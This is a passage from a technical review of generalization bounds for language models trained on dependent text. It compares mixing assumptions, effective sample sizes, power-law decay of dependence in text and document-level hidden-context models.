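With B = 10, a vocabulary of 8,000 and a context of 128 tokens, the bound guarantees an expected gap of at most 1 nat only if there are at least 215,000 training tokens for every nat of information in I. Language models are trained on far fewer tokens per parameter, so the bound is informative only if a model retains very little information about its data. For models with continuous parameters, I can be infinite, so Kavian and colleagues also prove a version that replaces the model with a compressed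 one that has nearly the same gap.

Their experiments varied the context from 2 to 128 tokens. On TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, longer contexts lowered both training and test loss, but training loss fell more, so the gap between them widened. The second data set, ETTh2, records the hourly oil temperatures of an electricity transformer, and they rounded these to 20 levels. Test loss fell from about 0.82 with two hours of history to about 0.73 with 32 hours, then rose slightly. The gap grew from about 0.07 to about 0.17. In a separate analysis, more than about 24 hours of history gave no reliable benefit.

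The measured gap grows with context length, as the theory predicts, but by less than predicted. Between contexts of 2 and 128, the factor 1 + 2ρ grows from 5 to 257, while the gap on ETTh2 less than triples. The experiments also don't isolate the effect of mixing, because a model with a longer context can fit its training data more closely even if the sequences mix fast.

### Two related mixing assumptions

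*Large Language Models as Markov Chains*, by Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues (2024), also measures dependence by comparing two coupled copies of a sequence, using a construction called a Marton coupling. The copies agree before position i and differ at i. The entry in row i and column j of a matrix Γ is the largest probability, over all such starts, that the copies still differ at position j. The bound's error term is proportional to ‖Γ‖/√n, so the effective sample size is n/‖Γ‖². On the repeating chain, the entries are 0.9^k at distance k = j − i, so ‖Γ‖ is about 10 and 10,000 rows count as about 100 independent ones.

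For a language model, the sequence consists of contexts, and each context shares all but one of its tokens with the next. With a context of K tokens, two copies of the sequence that differ in one token therefore differ in at least K successive contexts, and ‖Γ‖ is at least about K. Nine billion tokens with K = 1,024 would count as fewer than 9,000 independent examples. The bound also has no term for the choice of model, such as ln(1/P(h)), so it holds only for a model fixed in advance. Applying it to a model trained on the same data would need a further argument.

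Zekri and colleagues also gave language models sequences from random Markov chains and measured how well the models inferred the transition probabilities from the prompt. Slow mixing clearly increased the error at first, but beyond about 20 tokens, the error fell roughly as 1/√n in the newer models. This resembles regression with fresh noise, where slow mixing mainly lengthens the burn-in.

Ermilova, Yakupova and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Measure of Trust in Generative AI*, need a mixing condition for a different purpose. They judge whether to trust a small model's tokens by comparing its internal signals with those on earlier tokens where it agreed or disagreed with a larger model. The method depends on how accurately a sample estimates the distribution of a score. For n independent samples, the probability that the estimated distribution function is off by more than t anywhere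 is at most 2 exp(−2nt²). With t = 0.1 and a failure probability of 0.05, this bound requires 185 samples.

To cover dependent tokens, Ermilova and colleagues assume that α(k) decays exponentially and use a bound of the form

(n + s)² exp( −nt² / (32 s² (1 + ln n)) ),

for large enough n, where s is a spacing that must grow more slowly than √n. With s = n^(1/10), rounded down, the same accuracy takes about 59 million samples. If α(k) decays only like k^(−p), they prove a limit of C/(n^(q/2) t^(q+1)) for any q between 2 and p + 1. The failure probability then falls like a power of n instead of exponentially. For one distribution this may be acceptable, but a union bound over |H| models would need n to grow like |H|^(2/q) instead of ln|H|. They do not test whether the tokens satisfy either condition.

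### How slowly text forgets

Researchers usually measure dependence in text by the mutual information between two symbols a given distance apart. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (2025) finds that it drops quickly over the first 5 to 10 characters but remains detectable over thousands. In C4, a large collection of web pages, the decay is close to a power law. In Wikipedia, the mutual information is smaller and appears to fall faster beyond about 1,000 characters.

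*Rethinking the Relationship between the Power Law and Hierarchical Structures* (2025) measured the dependence between parts of speech instead. A power law fitted better than an exponential, with a reduced chi-squared of 0.26 compared with 0.98. However, a value near 1 is usually considered an acceptable fit, so this result does not rule out exponential decay.

Power laws in text are commonly attributed to the hierarchical structure of language, as *Power-Law Correlations Without Apparent Temperature-Tuned Criticality in Fixed-Tree Hierarchical Languages* (2026) notes. Words far apart in a text can be close in a tree of phrases, sentences and topics. If dependence decays exponentially with distance in the tree, it can decay like a power of distance in the text. However, *Rethinking the Relationship* found that a power law also fitted dependence in syntax trees better than an exponential did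 (0.11 compared with 1.3), so syntax alone does not seem to support this explanation.

If the vocabulary is finite and the mutual information between two tokens decays as a power of the distance between them, then α(k), β(k) and φ(k) cannot decay exponentially. The dependence between two tokens is also only a lower bound on the dependence between the stretches of text that contain them. *L²M* (2025) argues that two-token measurements miss dependence that involves many tokens, and proposes measuring the mutual information between two stretches of text instead. Many weak dependences can add up to a large β(k), as in the example of the million sensors.

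These measurements don't change the document bound, because it holds for any dependence within a document. If different documents are independent, a power law can hold only up to the length of a document. If text were instead one endless stream with β(k) = 1/k, the block method would yield only about 7,500 usable blocks from nine billion tokens, compared with the eight million documents.

The martingale theorem also still holds with the full number of tokens, because it needs no mixing. But its guarantee is less useful when forgetting is slow. If a text stays on one subject for a long time, its many contexts are similar and provide less information about other subjects. On the repeating chain, multiplying the gap for old contexts by 1/(1 − λ), or 10, gave a gap for fresh examples. If the dependence decays so slowly that its sum is infinite, there may be no such constant.

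Long-range dependence in text most weakens the bounds that discount by a mixing time. In a process with a finite memory, where every token is always possible, dependence on the past eventually decays exponentially. To match a power law over thousands of characters, the memory ρ in the bound of Kavian and colleagues would have to cover hundreds of tokens, at roughly four characters per token. For N documents of T tokens each, the bound gives an effective sample size of at most NT/(4ρ). OpenWebText documents average about 1,100 tokens, so this falls below the number of documents once ρ exceeds about 280. Beyond that point, counting each document as one example is simpler and gives a larger effective sample size.

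### Using both counts

Tokens far apart in a document can be dependent even if the process that generates them has a short memory. In *Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model*, Kong, Dexheimer and Schmidt-Hieber (2026) give each document a hidden context, such as friends meeting in a bar, which makes some words more likely throughout. The probability of the next token is proportional to the product of two factors, each of which uses only a fixed number of recent tokens. One factor represents general linguistic patterns and is the same in all documents. The other depends on the hidden context, which is drawn anew for each document.

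In this model, a learner can estimate the general patterns from all documents together, but has to infer a new document's context from that document's own tokens. Without further structure, it could not infer the context. With a vocabulary of 50,000, a given token appears on average 0.02 times in a document of 1,100 tokens, so counting what follows it provides almost no information. Kong and colleagues therefore assume that tokens with similar meanings have similar effects, which lets the learner use related words.

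Unlike the martingale bounds, their bound applies to new documents with new contexts, and it depends on both the number of documents and their length. But the training loss in the theorem includes only the prediction of each document's last token, whereas the loss in real training includes the prediction of every token. The theorem therefore does not show how much information the other predictions in a document add to the last one.
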